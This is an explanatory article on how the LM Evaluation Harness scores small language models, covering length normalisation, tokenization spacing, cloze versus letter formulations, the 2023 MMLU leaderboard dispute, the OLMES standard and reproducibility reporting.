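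When the model predicts the first token of "the water evaporates", it also outputs the probability of every other token that could follow the prompt, including "frost". Biderman and colleagues point out that a run for one answer therefore also gives the probability of any single-token answer to the same prompt, with no extra run needed.

### The space before the answer

The tokens in the table start with a space because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. For such a tokenizer, " frost" and "frost" are different tokens, and in the middle of ordinary text the word is nearly always encoded as the one with the space.

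If a prompt ends in a space, as in "Answer: ", the answer has to begin with a token that doesn't include the space. A separate space followed by such a token is rare in the model's training data, because the tokenizer normally merges a space with the word after it. The model may give the answer a very low probability for that reason alone.

The harness avoids this by keeping the space on the answer's side. By default it inserts one space between prompt and answer, and EleutherAI warns people who write templates not to add their own. EleutherAI's *LM Base Class*, the reference page for connecting a model to the library, likewise states that a space between words belongs to the continuation. If a prompt ends in a space anyway, the harness moves it to the front of the answer. It then splits the combined text into tokens and counts the tokens after the prompt's as the answer.

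Biderman and colleagues say that this gets most of the benefit but doesn't fully solve the problem. Tokenizing two pieces of text separately doesn't always give the same tokens as tokenizing them together. In Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, a prompt can end partway through what would normally be a single token.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much the space before the answer matters when a test scores answer letters instead of answer texts. It ran 15 models on MMLU, once with the space in the prompt and once with the space attached to the letter. Every model did better with the space attached, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and Gemma 3 4B from 56.3% to 58.0%. First place also went from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest gain, over 11%, was on another benchmark, HellaSwag.

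One variation in this experiment makes it fairly certain that tokens are the cause. With numbers as labels instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% on both versions of the test. Its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit, so the two versions were identical.

The effect on rankings looks milder for small models than the change at the top suggests. The seven models that have at most 8 billion parameters and are not labelled as instruction-tuned gained between 0.1 and 2.5 points on MMLU, and their order stayed the same. The harness's default is also the method that *Mind the Gap* recommends. The main danger is comparing a harness score with one from a library that treats the space differently.

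### Raw and length-adjusted accuracy

The score called acc treats the answer with the highest log-likelihood as the model's choice. In the puddle example that answer is "frost", because −6 is higher than −12, so the model gets the question wrong.

A good argument for this rule is that the raw log-likelihood corresponds to the chance that the model would produce exactly this continuation if it wrote freely after the prompt, as EleutherAI explains in an early note on scoring. The model in the example is about 400 times as likely to write "frost" as "the water evaporates".

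But that comparison isn't quite fair to the longer answer. A model that understands puddles could also write "because it evaporates", "evaporation" or "the sun dries it up", and each of these takes some of the probability away from the one wording on the list. "Frost" has fewer rival wordings. Length makes this worse. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every further token can only lower the sum or leave it where it is. (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, write that raw scores favour longer answers, which is backwards.)

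The usual remedy is acc_norm, which divides each log-likelihood by the length of the answer before picking the highest. "Frost" has 5 characters and scores −6 / 5 = −1.2. "The water evaporates" has 20 and scores −12 / 20 = −0.6. The longer answer now has the higher score, so the model gets the question right.

EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* lists both acc and acc_norm as default scores for multiple-choice tasks, so a results table often contains two different accuracies for the same run. The harness computes both from the same log-likelihoods, without running the model again.

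How often acc and acc_norm disagree depends partly on how much the options differ in length. One PIQA item asks what to do with boiled butter when it is ready, and the choices are "Pour it onto a plate" (20 characters) and "Pour it into a jar" (18). The two scores can disagree here only if the longer answer's log-likelihood is worse by less than about 11%. Gaps that small aren't especially rare when two options share most of their words, but the range is much narrower than in the puddle example, where one answer is four times as long as the other. Single-letter options all have the same length, so the two scores are always equal.

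### Bytes, characters or tokens?

Descriptions of acc_norm differ on how length is measured. EleutherAI's early note describes dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, and Biderman and colleagues repeat this. Pimentel and colleagues observed that in practice the harness divides by the number of characters. In the source code printed in EleutherAI's *Metrics*, acc_norm does divide by characters, and a separate score called acc_bytes divides by bytes.

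In English, dividing by bytes instead of characters hardly ever matters, because every unaccented letter, space and ordinary punctuation mark takes up one byte. An "é" takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three. Even in Chinese the choice has little effect, because if all the options consist of three-byte characters, switching to bytes divides every score by three and doesn't change their order. The two methods can rank the options differently only when the options differ in their mix of characters, for example if one is in digits and another in Chinese.

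The GPT-3 paper divided an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens for most tasks. The harness doesn't report this score because it depends on the tokenizer, and EleutherAI's note rules out scores that do. In the example, the per-token score of "frost" is −6 and that of "the water evaporates" is −12 / 4 = −3, so the longer answer wins. A second model might assign exactly the same probabilities to both answers but split "frost" into three tokens. Its per-token score for "frost" would then be −6 / 3 = −2, and "frost" would win. Only one of the two models would get the question right, even though their probabilities are identical.

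Hugging Face made the opposite choice and added a per-token score to its evaluation library, LightEval. Lighteval's *Probability Metric + New Normalization* reports that this score was better than acc_norm for most languages other than English. The two positions are compatible. A per-token score may well give a clearer picture of one model's progress during training, when the tokenizer stays the same. EleutherAI's objection is to comparing models with different tokenizers, which most published tables of small models do.

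### Mutual information

Length is only one reason why an answer can have a high or low probability regardless of the question. Common words and stock phrases also score well after almost any prompt. The mutual-information score corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question:

log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | null)

Here "null" stands for a prompt without content, such as an empty string, the special token that marks the start of a document, or a bare "Answer:". The difference measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

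Suppose the log-likelihoods without the question are −7 for "frost" and −19 for "the water evaporates". Then "frost" scores −6 + 7 = 1 and "the water evaporates" scores −12 + 19 = 7, so the longer answer wins. The question makes "frost" about 2.7 times as probable as it was without the question, and "the water evaporates" about 1,100 times as probable.

| Score | "frost" | "the water evaporates" | Choice |
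|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood (acc) | −6 | −12 | "frost" |
| Per character (acc_norm) | −1.2 | −0.6 | "the water evaporates" |
| Per token, with "frost" as one token | −6 | −3 | "the water evaporates" |
| Per token, with "frost" as three tokens | −2 | −3 | "frost" |
| Mutual information | 1 | 7 | "the water evaporates" |

The harness offers this score under the name acc_mutual_info, but not by default. It takes more computation, since the model has to process each answer a second time without the question. The GPT-3 paper used it for three datasets: ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams. According to EleutherAI's note, the paper's only stated reason for choosing them was that the score improved performance. That is a weak reason, because a rule that raises a model's score doesn't necessarily measure its knowledge better. Because GPT-3's published ARC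 results use this score, they are not directly comparable with either acc or acc_norm.

Mutual information can score strange answers too highly. Suppose a third option, "the water hibernates", has a log-likelihood of −27 without the question and −19 with it. A question about puddles makes the word "water" much more probable, so this option gains 8 and beats the correct answer, although the model assigns it a far lower probability than either of the others.

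In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho et al. (2026) propose a related score, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, also meant to isolate the effect of the question. They found that raw and length-adjusted scores are vulnerable to superficial features of the answer choices, while their own score stayed stable when they changed the choices. This fits what Chizhov and colleagues saw on HellaSwag, where most of the models' answers stayed the same without the passage. An ordinary log-likelihood score mixes how well an answer fits the question with how natural it is as text, and dividing by length doesn't separate the two.

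### Length bias and Bayesian accuracy

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that acc_norm, which divides by length, often over-corrects, replacing a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. The strength of the bias under either acc or acc_norm depends on how answer lengths are distributed in the benchmark.

Dividing log-likelihoods by answer length can change a model's answer to a yes-or-no question merely because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 41% and "yes" a probability of 30%. The log-likelihoods are about −0.9 and −1.2. Dividing them by two and three letters, respectively, gives −0.45 and −0.40, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The sensible score for a task like BoolQ is therefore acc, which doesn't divide by length.

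Over-correction with longer answers probably comes from how log-likelihood builds up. The start of an answer is hard to predict because it could be almost anything, while later parts often follow from earlier ones, as "ates" follows from "evapor". For example, if a model's typical answer, right or wrong, loses 4 units of log-likelihood at the start and another 0.4 for each character, a typical 5-character answer scores −(4 + 2) = −6 and a typical 20-character answer scores −(4 + 8) = −12.

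Those are exactly the log-likelihoods of "frost" and "the water evaporates", so for this model each answer is as probable as expected for its length, and neither log-likelihood is evidence that the model prefers that answer. Yet acc picks "frost" because it is short, and acc_norm picks "the water evaporates" because it is long, which spreads the starting penalty over 20 characters instead of 5. acc_norm gets the question right by luck, since the same bias would have made it wrong if "frost" had been correct.

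Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, relies on Bayes' rule, which has the general form

posterior probability ∝ likelihood × prior probability

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is what one assumes before looking at the evidence, and here it is an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. The score then computes the posterior probability of each candidate answer under that assumption. Doing so removes linear length effects, meaning any part of the score that rises or falls by a constant amount with each unit of length. In the puddle example, a linear correction would give back 0.4 per character. Both answers would end up at −4, a tie, which is the right verdict when the model has shown no preference beyond length.

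Oostermeijer found that Bayesian accuracy consistently had less length bias than acc or acc_norm across benchmarks and numbers of solved examples. Like them, it needs no extra runs of the model, so a developer could compute it from saved log-likelihoods.

Reducing length bias is a clear improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a better ranking of models. If two models have the same preference for long answers, it raises or lowers both their scores and may leave their order unchanged. The preference distorts the ranking mainly when it is stronger in one model. In some datasets, length can also be a real clue to the correct answer, if the writers needed more words to make that option precise. A score that ignores length would then give lower accuracies without being a worse measure.

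Given this finding, results such as the one from Chizhov and colleagues need careful interpretation. They found that Llama 3.2 1B did better on HellaSwag when the correct ending was the longest, but a score that over-corrects for length would produce this kind of gap even if the model had no preference for long endings.

### WinoGrande and LAMBADA

Some tasks don't fit the pattern of one prompt and several endings. In WinoGrande, the two candidates fill a blank in the middle of a sentence. According to a Japanese walk-through of the harness's code by the blogger iwiwi (2023), the harness puts each candidate into the blank, treats everything up to and including the candidate as the prompt, and scores the rest of the sentence.

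For the trophy puzzle, the harness would put each candidate answer in the prompt instead of the continuation. It would compare the probability of "is too large" after "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy" with its probability after "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the suitcase", then choose the candidate that makes this ending more probable.

This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties described above. The scored text is the same both times, so neither candidate can gain from being shorter, and dividing by length wouldn't change which one wins. The candidate is part of the prompt, so its probability isn't included in the sum, and it doesn't matter whether "trophy" is a rarer word than "suitcase". However, a general association between the ending and one of the two words can still affect the result. If people write about suitcases being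 too large more often than about trophies being too large, this pulls the model towards the wrong answer.

For LAMBADA, the harness uses the passage without its last word as the prompt and the missing word as the only continuation. Because there are no other candidates, acc has a different meaning here. The model scores a point if greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, would produce exactly the missing word.

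The harness can check whether greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would have produced the missing word without having the model generate any text. It runs the model over the passage and the word together and checks whether each token of the word was the most probable one at its position. A back end therefore answers every log-likelihood request with the sum of the log probabilities and a yes or no for whether every token passed this check.

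This is a much stricter test than multiple choice. In the passage where a man puts down the chains, "chains" must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, and a model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "shackles" scores no point. The test is lenient only in that it checks nothing after the last token of the missing word, so if the word is "sun", a model that would have gone on to write "sunlight" can still score a point.

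### Answers that the model writes

GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is the standard example of a task in which the model writes its answer. In the version in EleutherAI's guide for new tasks, the model uses greedy decoding and stops at the first blank line so that it doesn't generate another problem.

A filter then searches the text for a pattern, such as "The answer is" followed by a number, and compares what it finds with the right answer. The comparison can ignore capitalization and punctuation, or remove commas and dollar signs so that "$1,200" matches "1200". But if the model writes "That leaves her with 18 eggs" and the pattern requires "The answer is", the filter finds nothing and the model gets no credit for a correct solution.

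To limit this problem, a task can apply several filters to the same text and report a score for each. A large gap between a strict filter and a lenient one suggests that the model often has the right answer in an unexpected form. Biderman and colleagues call pattern matching a highly imperfect solution. No single pattern suits every model, and a pattern written for one style of answer favours the models that use it. The researchers urge developers to publish the models' outputs along with the scores, because readers need the outputs to tell a wrong answer from a badly formatted one.

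A task can also have the model write many answers to each question, such as 64, and then average their scores or take a majority vote. The default is one answer per question.

### From single questions to a percentage

The harness scores each question 1 or 0, then averages the results. One question accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the score on OpenBookQA and less than 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge.

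Reducing each question to a 1 or a 0 discards a lot of information. Qian and colleagues note that a model can make the correct answer steadily more probable during training, but its accuracy doesn't improve until that answer becomes the most probable one. If further training raised "the water evaporates" from −12 to −7, the model would be nearly 150 times as likely to write it, but "frost" would still be more probable at −6, and acc would stay at zero for this question. The harness also offers scores that would reflect the improvement, such as the log probability of the correct answer or its bits per byte.

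For a task made up of several parts, someone must also decide how to average the scores. Some MMLU subjects have many more questions than others. The official script averages over all the questions, which gives large subjects more weight, whereas averaging the subject scores would count every subject equally. According to Biderman and colleagues, the choice can change the result by several percentage points, and reports often don't mention which average was used.

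## Why does the same model get different scores on the same task?

Published scores for Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge run from 43.2% to 53.7%, although everyone tested the same model on the same questions. Gu and colleagues collected such scores from a leaderboard, four papers and a model card, and added their own under the OLMES standard:

| Source | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Method |
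|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 53.1% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | answer texts, 25 examples |
| Llama 2 paper | 45.9% | 49.4% | – | – | answer texts, no examples |
| Mistral 7B paper | 43.2% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – | unclear, no examples |
| Falcon paper | 45.9% | 49.4% | 54.9% | – | answer texts, no examples |
| OLMo paper | 48.5% | – | – | – | answer texts, no examples |
| Llama 3 model card | 53.7% | 67.6% | – | 78.6% | answer letters, 25 examples |
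| OLMES | 54.2% | 67.3% | 78.6% | 79.3% | better of the two, 5 examples |

Llama-3-8B scores barely higher than Llama-2-13B on the leaderboard but 11 points higher in the Llama 3 model card. Both results are labeled 25-shot ARC-Challenge.

### Three ways to ask the same question

The biggest differences come from whether the model sees the possible answers before it has to choose one. Here is the ARC question about minerals in the three usual forms (in a real prompt, each option and the word "Answer:" start on a new line):

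| Formulation | Prompt | Scored continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it? Answer: | luster / mass / weight / hardness |
| Multiple-choice | The same question, followed by: A. luster B. mass C. weight D. hardness Answer: | A / B / C / D |
| Hybrid | The same prompt as for multiple-choice | luster / mass / weight / hardness |

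In the cloze formulation, the harness's default for ARC, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores the full text of each answer. The multiple-choice formulation, which MMLU has used from the start, lists the answers with letters and scores only the letters. The hybrid formulation shows the same list but scores the answer texts. Because the answers are listed in the prompt, the first word or two usually identify which one the model is repeating, and the remaining words are nearly certain. Answer length therefore matters much less than in the cloze formulation.

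A cloze prompt doesn't include the other options, so an option such as "none of the above" is meaningless. When the options are lettered, a model has to identify the right answer and also match it to its letter, and many small base models can't do the matching.

### How much the formulation matters

GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze formulation and 26.5% when it has to answer with a letter, where guessing gives 25%. Biderman and colleagues, who ran both tests, looked at the model's output and concluded that the model fails to follow the letter format. They add that if the GPT-3 paper had used the letter format, EleutherAI would have seen scores at chance, might have decided that its training data was bad, and could have spent months looking for a fault that didn't exist.

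The effect can also go the other way. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B scores 50.1% in the cloze formulation and 72.4% with letters, while Llama-2-7B scores about the same in both (43.5% and 42.8%).

Gu and colleagues ran both formulations on 15 base models and ten tasks, with five solved examples each time. These are some of their results, with the cloze score first and the letter score second:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag |
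|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.4 / 24.1 | 31.1 / 26.5 | 48.0 / 23.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 38.1 / 26.4 | 33.6 / 26.2 | 60.8 / 26.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3 / 50.6 | 37.1 / 40.4 | 70.3 / 52.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 / 27.2 | 42.1 / 28.0 | 79.0 / 27.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 46.4 / 27.2 | 40.5 / 28.3 | 78.1 / 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 51.2 / 66.9 | 42.4 / 54.4 | 80.1 / 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1 / 79.3 | 51.1 / 66.6 | 81.8 / 63.8 |

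Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge when answering with letters. The same eight ranged from 31% to 50% in the cloze formulation, so only their cloze scores are very informative. The reverse is true for the strongest models. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze formulation.

A model's size doesn't determine whether it can answer multiple-choice questions by letter. StableLM2-1.6B can, but Falcon-7B can't, even though it has more than four times as many parameters. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B scores 2 points higher than StableLM2-1.6B in the cloze formulation but 23 points lower when the models answer by letter.

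Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 during training, using MMLU's validation questions. At first its letter scores stayed at chance while its cloze scores rose. After about 400 billion training tokens, the letter scores began to climb and overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off. The 400 billion figure comes from one model on one task and is not a general threshold, since the original OLMo-7B finished training with a letter score of 28.3% on MMLU.

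The Allen Institute for AI, which makes both OLMo models, announced the newer one with a 24-point improvement on MMLU, but in the cloze formulation it improved by 1.9 points. Most of the 24 points could come from learning to answer with letters. Alternatively, cloze scores level off for better models, so they could understate real progress. These two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

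Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families without solved examples. On average they scored as follows:

| Task | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
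| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Answer letters suit questions that require comparing options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". The cloze formulation suits tasks in which the model continues a text, as it learned to do in training. Solved examples narrow the gap because they help most in the formulation that suits a task less. Even with ten examples, that formulation often scores well below the other.

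For the smallest models, size doesn't reliably predict which formulation works better. In Gu and colleagues' extended results, Qwen2-0.5B does better on ARC-Challenge with letters, while the larger Llama-3.2-1B does better without them. Developers who compare training data on small, short runs generally stay with the cloze formulation. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes how to prepare training text in many languages, uses it because letter scores are random early in training.

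### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard ran on the harness, and Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference by running both programs, along with a third from Stanford's HELM project, on the same models:

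| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B led on the leaderboard's version of the test but came third on the other two. Among the small models, Falcon-7B scored just ahead of LLaMA-7B with the harness but almost 10 points behind it with the original code.

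All three programs listed the options with letters and gave five solved examples. They differed mainly in what they scored. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model produce its most probable next token and gave a point only if that was the right letter. The harness compared the log-likelihoods of whole answers. Hugging Face describes these answers as the letter followed by the text, but Biderman and colleagues say that harness versions before 0.4.0 scored the text alone, which is the hybrid formulation.

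The table fits the results on formulations. Models that could answer by letter scored lower in the harness, while models that couldn't, such as Falcon-7B, rose well above chance.

The prompts also differed slightly. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:". These differences probably affected the scores. HELM's rule is stricter than the original one, because a letter that beats every other token also beats the other three letters. With identical prompts, HELM could never give a higher score than the original implementation, yet it gave Falcon-7B 2.4 points more.

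The harness's contributors then changed its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. According to a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a tokenization problem in the leaderboard's version of the harness had also put LLaMA models at a disadvantage.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that outside researchers still often got lower MMLU scores than the models' makers reported. For example, Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% for a model that scored 65.2% in an outside test, both with five examples in the prompt. Stanford CRFM attributed much of the problem to developers who didn't publish enough of their prompts and didn't use open testing libraries.

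### The OLMES standard

OLMES is Gu and colleagues' attempt to end such disputes by fixing every choice in advance. It covers ten multiple-choice tasks, and its main rules are:

- **Examples:** every prompt contains the same five solved examples, which the researchers picked by hand from the training questions. They left out ambiguous ones and made sure that the right answers weren't nearly all the same letter.
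- **Prompt:** most prompts use "Question:" and "Answer:". HellaSwag and WinoGrande drop these words in the cloze formulation, so that the model simply continues a text.
- **Normalisation:** each task has one set way of adjusting cloze scores for answer length or for how common an answer is.
- **Formulation:** each model takes each task in both the cloze and the multiple-choice formulation, and the better score counts.
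- **Questions:** if a task has more than 1,500 questions, a fixed random sample of 1,000 is enough. MMLU is an exception and runs in full.

The choice of normalisation greatly affects scores on OpenBookQA. Pythia-1B scores 20.2% there by raw log-likelihood, 28.6% after division by the number of characters and 40.4% by mutual information, which OLMES prescribes for this task. A low OpenBookQA score in one report and a high one in another may come from the same model outputs. Gu and colleagues chose the methods partly because they gave the highest scores, which is a weak reason on its own. But they rejected division by characters on BoolQ, where it helped some models slightly, because they considered the gain an accident of word length.

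Once these rules are in place, small changes to the prompt or examples have little effect. Gu and colleagues tried a slightly different prompt, a different set of well-chosen examples, and both together, on five models and three tasks. The average over the four versions, including the standard one, was never more than 1.4 points from the standard score. Single versions varied a little more, as when Pythia-1B fell from 40.4% to 37.6% on OpenBookQA after both the prompt and the examples changed. These were all sensible prompts, however, and Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Sclar and others in which formatting and examples changed a model's accuracy on a task by as much as 80%.

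### Is it fair to take the better of two scores?

The rule exists so that one table can include both weak and strong models. With letters only, the bottom half of Gu and colleagues' list would score near 25%, while the cloze formulation alone would put the top half's scores close together. Under the rule, a model's failure with letters counts as a fault of the test, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure what the model knows.

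However, scores in the same column can come from different test formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 49.7% for Falcon-7B using the cloze format and 50.6% for StableLM2-1.6B using answer letters. Because the formats differ, the similar scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

A model's score also rises sharply when it learns to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. From OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424, the OLMES score on CommonsenseQA rises from 70.8% to 85.8%, while the cloze score barely changes, from 70.8% to 70.4%. Answering by letter may let the newer model show knowledge that the cloze formulation missed, or seeing the options may make the questions easier. The 15-point gain is therefore not enough evidence that the newer model has better common sense.

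Taking the better of two scores also adds a smaller bias due to chance. If a model is equally good at both formulations and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the better score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The true figure is lower because both tests use the same questions, so their errors are not independent. This bias affects only models whose two scores are close.

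Lee and colleagues object that picking the better formulation for a whole benchmark documents the problem without explaining it. They instead trained a small classifier to pick a formulation for each question, and the models' scores went up. But the classifier's input identifies the correct answer, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the test has become more accurate.

The better-of-two rule works well for summarizing models of very different strength. For two small models of similar strength, it's safer to report both scores for each and compare scores of the same type. If neither model can use letters, the rule gives the cloze score anyway, except in odd cases such as Pythia-1B on BoolQ, where it gives the letter score of 56.8% instead of the cloze score of 56.6%, although always answering "yes" would beat both.

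### Examples and wording

Adding solved examples to the prompt can raise a score by several points even when the formulation stays the same. Llama-2-7B scored 45.9% in the Llama 2 paper and 53.1% on the leaderboard, and both are cloze scores adjusted for length in characters. The main known difference is that the leaderboard put 25 examples in the prompt and the paper used none. Gu and colleagues report that going beyond five examples generally makes little difference.

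For a more recent model, *Mind the Gap* changed one feature of the MMLU prompt at a time. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B with letters (or numbers) as answers:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, no examples | 63.9% |
| Five solved examples | 65.8% |
| Letters in parentheses | 64.2% |
| Options in a different order (average) | 63.4% |
| Numbers in place of letters | 62.2% |
| Options before the question | 48.0% |

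Most of these changes move the score by less than 2 points, while attaching the space to the letter raises this model's score by 2.5 points. Putting the options before the question lowers the score by 16 points, so a prompt that departs from the usual exam layout can lower the score far more than a change in punctuation does.

Models that reason at length before answering seem less sensitive to the prompt and the randomness setting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions. This result doesn't carry over to base models, because they don't get to work out what kind of answer is expected before giving one.

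### Scoring rules and software versions

Changing only the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Pimentel and colleagues applied four rules to the same prompts, which contained no solved examples. On OpenBookQA, Mistral-7B beat Llama-2-70B by 64.6% to 61.2% when scored on the answer letters, but lost by 54.0% to 65.4% when scored on the raw log-likelihood of the full answers. On HellaSwag, Mistral-7B's score ranged from 61.2% to 81.0% depending on the rule.

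A new version of the harness can change a task's rules without changing its name. The clearest case is MMLU's switch from answer texts to answer letters. When Biderman and colleagues reran both forms, Mistral-7B's score rose from 48.3% with the old form to 58.6% with the new one, while Falcon-7B's fell from 29.1% to 25.4%. Task files have a version number so that users can notice such changes, but it helps only if reports include it.

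The way a program averages the MMLU subjects may change a score by less than the several points that Biderman and colleagues warn of. Across Gu and colleagues' 15 models, the two kinds of average differed by at most 1.6 points, and for most models by less than one.

Some models, including Google's Gemma, expect a special token that marks the start of a text. Gu and colleagues' standard includes adding this token. If a program leaves it out, the model gets an input unlike those it saw in training, and the resulting low score looks the same as one caused by a lack of knowledge.

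### Numerical precision and batch size

Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many questions the program processes in each batch. Differences in rounding can change which of two answers has the higher log-likelihood, though at a model's normal precision this should mostly happen only when the two are almost equal.

Compression can make a model's answers depend on which questions share a batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16-bit precision and in common 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They scored multiple-choice questions as plain text, as one would for a base model. In the 8-bit format, for each of six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as compression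 had. The blank padding added to shorter prompts also changed some answers. The 4-bit format didn't have this problem.

The scoring method also affected what compression seemed to do. After 4-bit compression, SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on HaluEval, a test of choosing a correct answer over a made-up one, changed as follows:

| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cloze, adjusted for length | +9.8 points |
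| Cloze, raw log-likelihood | +0.8 points |
| Letters, original order of options | −13.6 points |
| Letters, average of two orders | −7.3 points |

All of these changes except the second are statistically significant. Abbas and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the 4-bit format changing which answer position a model tends to choose. So a developer could publish either a clear gain or a clear loss from the same compressed model. Gu and colleagues' rule is to test a model at its default precision, and there is rarely a reason to do anything else when comparing base models.

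### What a report must state

"25-shot ARC-Challenge" is too little, as the two scores for Llama-3-8B show. To let someone else reproduce a score, a report has to give:

- the exact model and checkpoint, with the numerical precision, back end and batch size
- the harness version or code commit, and the name and version number of each task
- the formulation, and the full prompt if it differs from the task's default, including any start-of-text token
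- the number of solved examples and how the program chose them, with the random seed if it chose at random
- the score used, such as acc or acc_norm, and the kind of average if a task has several parts
- the number of questions, if the test used only a sample

A developer who uses unmodified harness tasks can describe most of the evaluation setup in a line or two by giving the library version and task names, which determine the prompt, the formulation and the available scores. For a modified task, Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the configuration file. They also ask developers to report how much they adjusted their prompts, and on which models, because a prompt tuned for one model gives it an advantage over the others.

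They advise developers not to copy a rival's score from a paper without checking that the same code produced it, which is stricter than common practice. Developers can run open models themselves, so they have little excuse for copying scores unchecked.

Even knowing the exact version of the code may not be enough to reproduce a score. In another Hugging Face discussion thread, a user asked which version of the harness the leaderboard ran, received the exact commit, and used it to test LLaMA-7B on five-shot MMLU. The user got 35.6%, while the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. Published model outputs would have helped here too. The harness can save its result for every question, so the user could have compared the leaderboard's file with their own to find where the runs began to differ.

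## How do developers compare small open models with these scores?

Developers usually present a harness comparison as a table with a row for each model, a column for each task and an average on the right. They use these tables to rank a new model against released ones. During development, they also use them to choose training data or an architecture, follow a training run, and check how much compression has lowered the scores.

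### A full example: L20-Edu-135M

Li's June 2026 study of seven very small models is an example of a comparison with released models. Li trained one of the seven, the 135-million-parameter L20-Edu-135M, on a single NVIDIA L20 graphics card to see how close it could come to models trained on large clusters. Training used about 13 billion tokens. The first 10 billion, which took about three days, came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value.

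Li used harness version 0.4.12 with the Transformers back end, 16-bit precision, no solved examples and every question in each task. Li tested the other six models the same way instead of copying their scores from elsewhere. The scores are acc_norm for HellaSwag, PIQA and both halves of ARC, and acc for LAMBADA and WinoGrande. The last column is the plain mean.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA | WinoGrande | Mean |
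|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 29.7% | 58.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| SmolLM-135M | 28.8% | 56.1% | 42.7% | 37.6% | 68.2% | 52.7% | 47.7% |
| L20-Edu-135M | 28.7% | 49.6% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 61.5% | 50.8% | 41.5% |
| OPT-125M | 22.1% | 39.9% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 62.0% | 51.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 22.6% | 39.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 23.1% | 36.4% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 59.8% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
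| Cerebras-GPT-111M | 21.0% | 35.1% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 34.9% |

L20-Edu-135M scores higher on average than the four older models but lower than Hugging Face's two SmolLM models. Its half-point lead over OPT-125M depends on which tasks are included. L20-Edu-135M is almost 10 points ahead on ARC-Easy, while OPT-125M is more than 12 points ahead on LAMBADA. Without ARC-Easy, OPT-125M would have the higher mean, 41.2% against 39.9%.

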